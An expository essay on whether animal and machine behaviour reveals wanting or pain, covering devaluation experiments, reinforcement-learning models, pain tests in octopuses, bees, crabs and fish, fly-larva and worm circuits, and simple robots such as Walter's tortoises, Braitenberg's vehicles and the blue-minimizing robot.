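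The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that a success rate of around 30 per cent might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. Then the rule changed so that pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon kept pecking and got nothing until the signal lost its attraction and the pecking stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A low but tolerable rate of reward can't explain the pattern, because the pecking returned just after the pigeon had got food by not pecking. The pigeon seems to have been reacting to a sign of food, regardless of what its pecking did.

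This is a good answer for the pigeon, but the chicks seem less clear. Chick No. 3 learned to look away from the cup and sidestep until a piece of glittering tape above it was straight ahead, and succeeded in all but 6 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. A person on a bicycle with reversed steering also repeatedly turns the wrong way while wanting to stay upright. In both cases, one process selects the goal and a more automatic one carries out the movement, and reversing the feedback disrupts the automatic one. So the reversed runway is good evidence that a chick's walking does not depend on a belief about walking, but weaker evidence that the chick doesn't want the food.

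### Stored values and models of consequences

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a mathematical account in *Nature Neuroscience* of how one brain could produce both actions and habits. They used two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from reward. A model-free learner stores a number for each action, which is a running average of how good the results have been. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how valuable each result is, and calculates the action's value when it has to choose.

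Suppose that half of a rat's presses produce a pellet, that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat, and that wandering about the box is worth 1. The model-free learner has a value Q for pressing, which it corrects after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the worth of whatever the press has just produced, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After long training, Q hovers around 5. The model-based learner multiplies the chance of a pellet by the value of a pellet and also gets 5, so both learners press. Now the rat eats the pellets in another cage and falls ill, and their value drops to −2:

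| | Before the illness | After the illness, before any new press |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of pressing (model-free) | 5 | 5 |
| Calculated value of pressing (model-based) | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |
| Value of wandering about | 1 | 1 |

The model-based learner stops pressing at once. The model-free learner continues at first, because pressing has never led to a bad result and so its Q hasn't changed. The test delivers no pellets, so r is 0, and if α is 0.1, Q falls by a tenth with every press. After 16 presses Q is below 1, and the learner stops. It stops no sooner than a learner whose pellets never made it ill, so experimenters compare the two groups instead of just checking whether the pressing stops.

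Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain runs both methods and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The model-based method makes good use of a few experiences, so it dominates early in training. But working through a chain of consequences introduces errors, and after long training the stored values become more reliable. This would explain Adams's result.

A model-based learner is as mechanical as a model-free one, since both do arithmetic on stored numbers. If a rat passes the devaluation test, we learn which kind of mechanism was controlling its behaviour. A mechanism that uses the present value of an outcome to choose an action fits the definition of wanting, and passing the test requires nothing more.

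### Eleven thousand key presses

People have many habits, but habits are hard to produce in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that only one experiment published until then had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. It describes five attempts to get the same effect, all of which failed.

In one experiment similar to the hot-stove case, a signal warned each of 74 students of an unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing a foot pedal in time. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student so. Presses in response to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for the wrist that was still connected. The longer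 practice made no reliable difference. A second experiment replaced the shocks with loud noises and gave some people 96 trials with each signal, but it also produced no clear habit.

In another experiment, people pressed keys for popcorn and M&Ms. One group practised on a single day and made about 2,100 presses on average, while the other practised on three days and made about 11,400. Everyone then ate as much as they liked of one snack. Both groups then pressed less for that snack, to a similar extent. In a further test that required quick responses, they pressed about 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other. The group with more practice was more likely to report pressing "without having to consciously remember to". So an action can feel more automatic with practice and still depend on what the person wants.

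These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues did see some presses for snacks that people no longer wanted, and they point out that a healthy adult may form a habit but override it. Three days is also a short time compared with the 66 days that a new everyday habit took to form, on average, in a diary study they cite.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, therefore moved the experiment to people's own phones. Participants could open a game at any time to dig for gold worth real money, and each visit cost a little gold. On the third day for one group, and the tenth for two others, the game announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold found that day would be worthless. The statistical model's estimates were that visits then fell by about 88 per cent after the short training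 and by 77 and 72 per cent after the long. The smaller falls after long training look like a weak effect of habit. The researchers' score for each individual's flexibility showed no difference between short and long training (0.47 against 0.45), possibly because only some of the people with long training had formed the habit.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the first version of the task required excluding around half the participants, and the second around 30 per cent.

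These results count against the general claim that wanting explains none of what people and animals do. Rats with moderate training and people with extensive training change what they do when the outcome loses its value, before they have had any bad experience of the action.

De Wit and colleagues also note a problem with dividing all behaviour into habitual and goal-directed. When a person keeps responding for a reward that has lost its value, the devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control. In the studies they cite, people who did more model-based learning in a separate task also adjusted better to devaluation, but the amount of model-free learning did not predict this adjustment. Stored values may therefore be a poor model of human habits, even if working through consequences is a good model of people's goal-directed behaviour.

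### Why withdrawal is weak evidence of pain

Pain needs a different test, because an animal could pass the devaluation test without feeling anything, and an animal that acted only from habit or reflex might still suffer.

Withdrawal alone doesn't show that an animal wants something or feels pain, because a spinal cord cut off from the brain can produce it. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a local circuit is less likely to produce. They mainly use four kinds of test, all with weaknesses that experiments on spinal animals help to expose.

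Learned avoidance is the most familiar test. If an animal keeps away from a place where something hurt it, the harm has affected more than the limb. What the animal learns matters, though, because rats' spinal cords can learn to keep a leg out of reach of a shock. Changes in the cord can explain a raised leg more easily than they can explain why an animal stays away from a place hours later.

Wound care is behaviour that an animal directs at an injury, such as licking, guarding or limping. Pflüger's frog had no brain and still wiped acid from its thigh, so brief attention to an irritated spot is weak evidence of pain. Care is stronger evidence if it continues after the stimulus has gone and changes what else the animal does.

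Painkillers provide another test. A local anaesthetic that stops signals from the skin will abolish a reflex along with any pain, so losing the response does not show that the animal was in pain. It is more informative if an animal seeks out a painkiller only when it is injured. Danbury and colleagues reported in 2000 that lame broiler chickens ate more of a feed containing the painkiller carprofen than birds that were not lame, and that the lamest birds ate the most.

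Robyn Crook combined three of these tests in a 2021 experiment on octopuses. She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm. The octopuses later avoided the chamber in which they had felt its effects, which they had previously preferred, and they used their beaks to strip a small patch of skin from the injection site. The acid-injected octopuses also came to prefer a chamber in which they had received a local anaesthetic, while those given only salt water, which had nothing to relieve, did not. A spinal reflex might explain the attention to the arm, but it would not explain the rest well.

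### Heated feeders and electrified shells

The remaining kind of test is the trade-off. If an animal accepts more harm for a better reward, its response to harm is at least not fixed.

In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between heated and unheated feeders. The heated ones were at 55 °C and always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The unheated ones held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the trial. When all the feeders held 40 per cent, the bees avoided the heated ones. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more the bees fed from the heated ones. They told the feeders apart by colours they had learned beforehand, so a loss of sensitivity to heat in their nerve endings, caused by the sugar, can't fully explain the effect.

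In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Hermit crabs live in empty sea snail shells and prefer those of some species to others. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left a shell of the kind they prefer. Most crabs stayed in their shells at the strength of shock used. When Elwood and Appel then offered these crabs a new shell, those that had been shocked were more likely to approach it and move in. They also approached it faster and inspected it for less time. This result is more interesting than the evacuation because the shocks had stopped by then but still affected how much the crabs wanted to move.

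A reflex in the textbook sense would send the crab out of either shell at the same strength of shock. But the dog's spinal cord already ranks withdrawal above scratching, and a graded compromise is not much more complex than a ranking. A bee could make one by subtracting 15 from the sugar percentage of any feeder with the hot colour and going to whichever feeder has the higher total. A heated feeder with 40 per cent sugar would then score 25, so the bee would choose it over unheated sugar at 10 or 20 per cent and reject it at 30 or 40. If the choice were also somewhat random, preference would shift gradually, as it did in the experiment. The bee wouldn't even have to subtract at the feeder, because it could have stored a single value for each colour, like the model-free rat.

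The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine made a version of this objection in 2020. Using the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 nerve cells, as a contrast case, she argued that the usual behavioural indicators of pain are not yet fit for their purpose. Defenders of trade-off tests answer that weighing heat against sugar requires a central, common scale of value, and that pain seems to provide one in people. They may be right, but simply subtracting one value from another also requires a common scale, and experimenters have even given language models choices of this kind in words. A trade-off is therefore good evidence that a response is not a fixed reflex, but only modest evidence of pain.

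The bumblebee experiment could also be adapted to test wanting. After the bees had learned the colours, an experimenter could pair the sugar, elsewhere, with something that made them ill, and see whether they stopped tolerating the heat before they had tasted the sugar again. If they did, that would suggest that a bee puts up with the heat to get the sugar, but would leave open whether the heat hurts.

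### The dispute over fish

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour can show if fish feel pain. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle reported identifying 22 nociceptors on the faces and heads of rainbow trout. They also injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of some trout. Both groups rocked from side to side, and the fish injected with acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Both groups also took almost three times as long to start feeding again as fish that had been injected with salt water or only handled. Sneddon later found that morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing.

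Brian Key, a neuroscientist, argued in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that no such evidence could be enough. In his view, the feeling of pain in people depends on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which can produce it because it has distinct layers of cells and dense connections between regions. He held that fish have neither a cortex nor anything else with that structure, and concluded that they do not feel pain and that whatever they do after an injury must come from processes that involve no feeling.

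Sneddon and many others replied that different structures can do the same job. Key's argument is weakest where it moves from people to all animals. Damage to a human brain can show that people use their cortex for pain, but not that every animal needs one to feel it. Birds also lack a layered cortex of the mammalian kind, and few people deny that they feel pain. Key is right, though, that rocking and rubbing are not themselves pain, and the behaviour has not always been easy to reproduce. Newby and Stevens injected trout with acetic acid in 2008 and saw no rocking or rubbing and no delay in feeding.

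Sneddon's work on zebrafish offers a better case. The fish normally preferred a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one. After an injection of acid, they spent time in the bare tank if its water contained a painkiller. This is hard to dismiss as a reflex to acid, since the fish gave up something they otherwise liked. Someone who accepts the strong form of Key's first premise will still dismiss it, and no behavioural experiment could change their mind.

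### Eight criteria

The philosopher Jonathan Birch and four colleagues at the London School of Economics tried to make such judgements more systematic in a 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. They looked for eight things:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
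4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its responses to harm.
5. It trades off harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a common scale of value.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with other things, beyond merely becoming more or less responsive.
8. It shows that it values a painkiller when injured.

Birch and colleagues regarded no single criterion as decisive. They graded the evidence by how many criteria they were highly confident an animal met, and called it strong at five and very strong at seven. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. Parliament then extended the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 to cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and to decapods, such as crabs and lobsters.

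Gibbons, Birch and others applied the same list to insects in 2022 and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch argued that such evidence should be enough to justify precautions even where it falls well short of proof. Kristin Andrews, Birch and Jeff Sebo defended the general approach in *Science* in 2025, arguing that researchers should look in other animals for features that go with conscious experience in people and treat them as evidence that makes experience more likely.

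Counting criteria can mislead, although it seems a sensible way to decide how to treat a lobster. The criteria are not independent, because an animal with a central brain and good nociceptors will probably also learn from harm. Some criteria are also much stronger evidence than others. A simple machine could meet the trade-off criterion by subtraction. Seeking a painkiller only when injured is harder to explain so simply, because the drug's value to the animal must depend on the animal's own condition. Even so, a learner with stored values might manage this if its injury served as one of the cues. The count also depends on how much researchers have studied the animal. The insect review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but for many kinds of insect this was because nobody had done the experiment.

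## Simple animals and simple machines whose workings are known

People can disagree about what a lobster's behaviour means partly because nobody knows everything that happens between its nociceptors and its muscles. Researchers have traced much of this path in some smaller animals, and an engineer can know all of it in a machine. The explanation claim should be strongest in these cases. If someone can list every part and predict the behaviour from the list without mentioning wanting, there seems to be nothing left for wanting to explain.

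### Loeb's caterpillars

In the decades around 1900, the physiologist Jacques Loeb tried to explain much of animal behaviour by "tropisms". According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, he took the idea from botany. Some plants turn their leaves until light falls on them symmetrically, and Loeb thought many animals worked in a similar way. In his account, light from one side makes the muscles on each side of the body contract unequally, so the animal turns until both sides receive the same amount of light. It then moves straight towards the light or, in other species, straight away from it.

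One of Loeb's examples was the caterpillar of the brown-tail moth, which climbs to the tips of branches in spring and eats the new buds. When he put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube, with one end towards a window and leaves at the other, they gathered at the bright end and starved. This suggests that the climb is a response to light, though it looks like a search for food. He also found that caterpillars stopped moving towards light once they had eaten, which in nature lets them climb down from a branch they have stripped. So even in Loeb's own example, the response to light depends on whether the animal has eaten.

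In 1918 Loeb supported his theory with a machine that two American engineers, John Hays Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, had built a few years earlier. It was a box on wheels. At the front were two selenium cells, which conduct electricity better in the light. When one cell received more light than the other, the steering turned the machine towards that side. This "electric dog" followed a person carrying a lamp around a dark room. Loeb saw no more reason to attribute sensations or curiosity to lower animals than to the machine.

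The machine shows that comparing two light readings is enough to produce this behaviour, but not that caterpillars work the same way, because a machine built quite differently could also follow a lamp. The starving caterpillars are better evidence that the climb isn't a search for food, although they may have wanted the leaves and failed to detect them.

### A single cell with several responses

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought Loeb's account was too simple, and his most striking evidence came from *Stentor roeseli*. This trumpet-shaped organism is a single cell, just large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food by beating the tiny hairs (cilia) around its mouth. Jennings reported in the early 1900s that when he repeatedly released a cloud of red powder over a *Stentor*, it first bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia,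 then contracted into its tube, and finally let go and swam off. The powder was the same each time, so the change in response had to come from a change in the cell.

Jennings remarked that if an amoeba were the size of a dog, we would readily attribute hunger and desire to it. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, treat Jennings's experiments as evidence for agency, against Loeb's insistence that life is only physical chemistry. But *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* points out that Jennings also looked for mechanisms that link sensing to movement. He and Loeb disagreed about how much happens between stimulus and response, and a mechanism could produce all of it.

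Biologists came to distrust the *Stentor* results after 1967, when Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce them. However, Reynierse and Walsh had been unable to get *Stentor roeseli* and had used a related species that prefers to swim, and the animals swam away as soon as they released the powder. Dexter and colleagues bought the right species, but Jennings's powder rarely had any effect on it, so they used plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a toxic preservative, and filmed the results.

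Every response that Jennings had described appeared, but few cells went through the whole sequence. The order was still far from random. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 had also bent away or changed the beating of their cilia. When a cell contracted and also bent or changed its cilia's beating, the contraction came later in 40 of 44 cases. In one rare case, the same pulse of beads reached two cells, and they responded differently.

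Dexter and colleagues then counted how many cells were still attached after each contraction. If a cell lets go with probability p after every contraction, whatever has happened before, the proportion still attached after k contractions is

(1 − p)ᵏ

The data fitted an exponential decline at a rate of 0.689 per contraction, so p = 1 − e^(−0.689), or about 0.50. About half the remaining cells let go after each contraction, as if each had an even chance of doing so.

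A simple mechanism could explain the results, though Dexter and colleagues write that the organism "changes its mind" about how to respond. If each pulse adds to some quantity in the cell, and bending, contracting and letting go have successively higher thresholds, the responses will tend to occur in Jennings's order. Dexter and colleagues also couldn't exclude the possibility that azide was building up around the cell. The coin toss counts against the idea that the cell runs out of patience, because a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to let go than one that has contracted once.

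Jennings was right that a fixed response to a stimulus can't explain this behaviour. But *Stentor* is a poor test of the explanation claim, because nobody knows its mechanism. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that the processes behind such behaviour in single cells are still unclear. A single-celled organism can be harder to explain than an animal with thousands of neurons that researchers can switch on and off.

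### The larva that rolls away from heat

The fruit fly larva has a nervous system of this kind. Small wasps pierce its skin to lay eggs inside it, and by one estimate more than 60 per cent of larvae in the wild fall victim to them. A larva under attack rolls sideways like a corkscrew and then crawls away fast.

Fruit fly larvae roll away from heat. Tracey, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *painless, a Drosophila Gene Essential for Nociception*, touched larvae with a probe and found that they rolled if it was hotter than 38 °C, but not if it was unheated. Neurons in the skin also began to fire strongly above 38 °C. Larvae with a mutation in *painless*, a gene for a channel in the cell membrane, lacked this firing and had a defective response to heat. Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama (2023), in *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, add that rolling starts late between 38 and 42 °C and immediately between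 42 and 52 °C. Above 54 °C, larvae rarely withdraw, perhaps because the probe injures them too quickly.

To find the path from these neurons to the muscles, Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015), in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*, photographed thin slices of the nervous system under an electron microscope and traced the connections from slice to slice. The shortest route has four stages:

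1. Nociceptors in the skin respond to heat or to a wasp's sting.
2. They excite cells called Basins in the nerve cord, the larva's counterpart of a spinal cord. Some Basins also receive signals from neurons that detect vibration, such as the beating of a wasp's wings.
3. Intermediate cells in the cord pass the signal on.
4. It reaches a single pair of cells called Goro, after a Japanese word for rolling, which act as a command to roll.

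Ohyama and colleagues activated cells at different stages by giving them a channel that opens at about 30 °C and then warming the larva:

| Cells activated | Larvae that rolled |
|---|---|
| Basin-4 | 45% |
| Basin-1 and Basin-4 | 70% |
| The Goro pair | 76% |

Researchers could also predict from the wiring which cells combine signals of harm and vibration. The sensory neurons for harm and vibration connected to 301 cells in the mapped part of the cord, but only two types, Basin-2 and Basin-4, consistently received more than five connections from both kinds of sensory neuron. Recordings confirmed the prediction for Basin-4, whose response to harm and vibration together was greater than the sum of its responses to each alone. The behaviour was also consistent with the prediction. Vibration alone caused almost no rolling, but it made rolling much more likely when the sensory neurons for harm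 were active.

The experiments on spinal frogs left open what the brain does while it is still attached. In the larva, the brain contributes to escape, even though the nerve cord can organise rolling without it. Activating the Basins could still excite Goro after the experimenters had removed the brain. But another route runs from the Basins up to the brain, where it gathers signals from the whole body, and back down to Goro. When Ohyama and colleagues silenced cells on the upward part of this route in intact larvae, fewer larvae rolled.

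Activating Basin-4 produced rolling and then a fast crawl, while activating Goro produced rolling without the crawl. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* identifies inhibitory cells just below the brain that help to end the rolling and start the crawling.

The path is not completely known. Ohyama and colleagues activated the nociceptors artificially instead of using a hot probe, and Boivin and colleagues describe another route to rolling that doesn't pass through Goro. Still, no stage of the route that Ohyama and colleagues traced needs to represent an outcome such as escaping the wasp. If an experimenter made rolling press the larva harder against the probe, this route would still make it roll.

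### Hunger in the circuit

About a quarter of the larvae did not roll even when Ohyama and colleagues activated the command cells directly, so the wiring doesn't guarantee the response. Boivin and colleagues list several things that change how readily larvae roll. Young larvae roll less in response to heat than older ones. Larvae with skin damage from ultraviolet light become more sensitive and roll in response to previously harmless stimuli. Larvae raised in food containing an irritant chemical roll less, because cells that release serotonin weaken the signal from the nociceptors to the next cells in the circuit.

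*Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* describes how hunger can change a larva's response to a puff of air. The larva usually either hunches or swings its head from side to side, and two groups of inhibitory neurons compete to determine which it does. A slight change in feeding makes the neurons that promote hunching less active and the neurons that prevent it more active, so the larva hunches less and swings its head more. Signalling molecules carry information about feeding to these neurons.

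The larva's hunger is a motivational state whose mechanism researchers have largely worked out. It doesn't meet the definition of wanting, because it could favour head-swinging without the larva expecting any particular result, just as a full stomach turned off the response to light in Loeb's caterpillars. Evolution could have set this bias because hungry larvae that moved about found more food.

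Hunger also affects withdrawal from heat in mammals. *Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila* cites an experiment in which hungry cats were less likely to withdraw from painful heat on the skin while they were eating. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* cites evidence that hunger also weakens people's responses to pain. The cat experiment comes close to the test needed for the explanation claim, because the heat stays harmful while the animal's interest in something else changes. Its result counts against the strict form of the claim, in which the withdrawal is the same whatever the animal wants. But eating and hunger change many things in the body, and the signal that suppresses withdrawal could come from the taste of food rather than a desire for it. Devaluing the food, as in the test suggested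 for bumblebees, could separate these two explanations.

### Three hundred and two neurons

In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In 1999 Wittenburg and Baumeister described how the worm withdraws from heat. It reverses and sets off in a new direction if the heat is at its head, and speeds forwards if the heat is at its tail. Later experiments identified sensory neurons for heat at both ends. Signals from the head reach a small set of interneurons that drive backward crawling, while other interneurons drive forward crawling. Someone who knows which end is hot can therefore use the map to predict which way the worm will go.

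Predicting more than this is hard. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* calls it very challenging to build valid models of the worm's nerves and body, even with a complete map of its neural connections. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues found part of the reason by activating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording from the others. Signals often spread differently from what the map would suggest, partly because the map leaves out molecules that some neurons release and that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to.

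The worm's behaviour also depends on how hungry it is. In 2016 Dipon Ghosh and colleagues put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of their bodies, with the smell of food on the other side. Hungry worms were more likely to cross. A person who ran through a fire to reach food would be doing something similar, but in the worm the researchers traced much of the effect to a few neurons and a signalling molecule called tyramine. Irvine had this kind of trade-off in mind when she used this worm to question behavioural tests of pain.

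### Computing behaviour from a wiring map

Researchers have also mapped the wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate more than 125,000 of its cells. Each simulated cell added up the signals it received, leaked some of the total away, and fired when the total reached a threshold. The researchers set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses on the map, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the transmitter the cell probably used. When they activated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which cells take part in this response.

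In a 2025 preprint, Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated a fly's nerve cord and gave it a steady signal of the kind that descends from the brain. The simulation had no instructions for when to move a leg, but its leg motor neurons began to fire rhythmically, as in walking. By removing cells until the rhythm failed, the researchers narrowed its source to a circuit of three neurons.

These models support the explanation claim for tasting sugar and stepping, because simple cells and their connections are enough to produce the right activity. We learn less from them about behaviour that depends on an animal's needs. The simulated brain of 2024 had no hunger, no memory of past meals and no body, so researchers couldn't have used it to find out whether a fly seeks sugar for a purpose.

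An animal may want something even if no cell in its simulation is labelled "wanting". The activity of a thousand cells together could represent an outcome and guide action towards it. The simulation would then contain that state, but someone would have to look for it.

### Purpose as feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose for both animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, they called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A clock isn't purposeful in this sense, although people make clocks for a purpose, because it doesn't move towards any final condition.

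Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's central idea was negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the next movement. A torpedo homing in on a ship works this way, since any drift to one side produces a correction to the other. A frog striking at a fly doesn't use feedback in this way if the strike is too quick to correct once it has begun. They compared patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, to machines with badly adjusted feedback. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand overshoots, swings back too far, and may spill the water on the way.

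The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose was too broad. Nearly everything that happens ends in some definite relation to something else, so a stone that rolls into a ditch might qualify. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that "purpose" is useful in science only if observers can recognise it from what a thing does, without speculating about what is inside. Requiring feedback excludes the stone, because it does not correct its path if something pushes it off course.

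Taylor's other objection, that people can pursue things that don't exist, is harder to answer. Suppose the cook goes to a drawer for her oven gloves, not knowing that someone has thrown them away. She is looking for the gloves, even though there are none for her movements to reach a definite relation to, and no signal from them can correct her steps. To explain this, we need something in the cook that stands for the gloves. A homing torpedo can follow a ship without anything in it that stands for the ship, as long as the ship keeps making a noise.

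Negative feedback is therefore enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but not every kind of purpose. The brainless frog that wipes its thigh until the acid is gone would probably count as purposeful under the 1943 definition.

### Tortoises and vehicles

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small robots in 1948 and 1949 to see how much behaviour he could get from very few parts. Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises, each had a light sensor, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, two motors, and two amplifying valves that acted as nerve cells. The light sensor turned with the steering, so a tortoise wandered in loops and scanned the room. When the sensor detected a moderate light, the scanning stopped and the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light made it veer away.

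Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch with a battery charger. A tortoise with a full battery approached the hutch and then turned away from the glare. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifier became less sensitive, the lamp no longer registered as too bright, and the tortoise drove in and recharged. Nothing inside it represented the hutch, the charger or a full battery, though it is natural to say that it went home because it was hungry. If Walter had disconnected the charger, the tortoise would have kept driving into the hutch whenever its battery was low, however often it failed to recharge there.

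*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is a book of thought experiments about imaginary machines. The simplest machine has one temperature sensor connected to one motor, so it moves faster in warm places and slower in cold ones. Someone who watched it swim in a pond would say it was restless and disliked warm water.

The next vehicles have two sensors at the front and a driven wheel on each side. Suppose there is a hot object ahead and to the left, the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4, and each unit of heat adds a centimetre a second to the speed of a wheel. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns at a rate of

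(right wheel speed − left wheel speed) ÷ 10 radians a second

where a positive number means a turn to the left. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the result is (4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.2, a turn to the right of about 11 degrees a second, away from the heat. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the heat at the same rate. Braitenberg also considered sensors that slow the wheels down. If the wheels run at 10 centimetres a second without any heat, and each unit of heat takes one off, there are four possibilities:

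| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, heat speeds up the wheel | 6 | 4 | Turns away, then slows down as it gets farther off |
| Crossed, heat speeds up the wheel | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the heat and hits it at speed |
| Same side, heat slows down the wheel | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the heat and comes to rest near it |
| Crossed, heat slows down the wheel | 6 | 4 | Approaches slowly, turns away and speeds off |

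Braitenberg described these vehicles in emotional terms, calling the first a coward, the second aggressive, the third in love, and the fourth fond of its source but watchful for others. He was partly joking, but he also made a serious point about method, that building such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism by watching it. An observer who saw only the behaviour would almost certainly guess at something more complicated than two wires.

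Swapping a coward's two wires would send it straight into the heat it might have seemed to want to avoid. The vehicle has no part that could register the mistake or find a way round it. The same reversal disrupted Hershberger's chicks, although at least one of them found a way round it.

### A prosthetic hand with a reflex

Engineers have built a version of the textbook reflex. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes experiments in which people used signals from their forearm muscles to make a prosthetic hand grip a brass tube of water. The hand stood on a table, and only two of the six users were amputees.

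The hand's temperature sensor takes about six seconds to settle, which would be too slow to protect it. The controller therefore measures how steeply the reading rises in the first 0.75 seconds and uses this to estimate where it will end up, with an average error of about 8 per cent. If the hand is gripping something and the estimate is above 60 °C, a current I goes to a simulated interneuron, whose voltage v changes according to

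v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

The second variable, u, pulls the voltage, v, back down after it rises. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the simulated cell fires and v drops to −65. The cell's output strengthens the command to open the hand and, through an inhibitory cell, weakens the command to close it, just as the spinal cord relaxes one muscle while it contracts the opposing one.

At the same moment, the buzzing that users felt on their arms, which told them how hard the hand was gripping, changed to a tingle as a warning of heat. They then had to open the hand deliberately. The median times, measured from the moment of gripping, were:

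| | Command to the hand changes | Hand has let go |
|---|---|---|
| With the artificial reflex (six users, tube at 65 °C) | 0.75 s | 1.39 s |
| Without it (four of the six, tube at 62.5 to 80 °C) | 1.32 s | 1.93 s |

The reflex saved roughly half a second, although the people and temperatures differed somewhat between the two rows. The 0.75 seconds is the time the controller takes to estimate the temperature, not a measure of anyone's speed.

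For the hand, the explanation claim is as well supported as it could be, because the hand's makers can write down every step and none involves wanting the hand to stay cool. The controller represents the temperature that the sensor will reach, but not what opening the hand would achieve. It would open the hand in the same way if that spilled boiling water over the user.

The designers distinguish cases in which the user and the reflex act together from cases in which the user wants to hold on, but they tested only the first kind. As built, the reflex drives the opening command to its maximum and removes the closing command, so the hand would presumably drop the cook's dish however much she wanted to bring it to the table. For her wish to affect the hand's response, she would have to supply a further signal.

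### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) uses an imaginary machine to argue that we are too quick to see goals. The robot moves forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything whose blue reading is above a threshold. An observer would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then imagines a grey projector in the room that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires repeatedly at the hologram, without effect, and never at the projector. When someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it does not resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Whoever built the robot had the goal of destroying blue objects, but the robot's code does not contain that goal.

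Alexander also gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence that understands projectors but cannot alter the program. With the lens in place, the module knows that the laser is hitting yellow things and wonders why it can't summon the will to destroy blue ones. Alexander uses this to suggest that people, too, may mistake their behaviour for the pursuit of goals. But one reader objected that the module can only watch. When a person learns what a projector is, they often do change where they aim, so the comparison assumes what Alexander would need to show.

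Another reader argued that finding the robot's program explains its goal and doesn't show that it has none. On this view the robot is a control system that keeps the number of blue objects at zero, and its failure with the hologram is one that any control system can have. Alexander answered that no quantity in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He seems right. Nothing in the robot represents a world with less blue in it, although the robot does respond to feedback. It stops firing at an object it has destroyed because the object no longer looks blue, as the frog stops wiping when the acid no longer stings.

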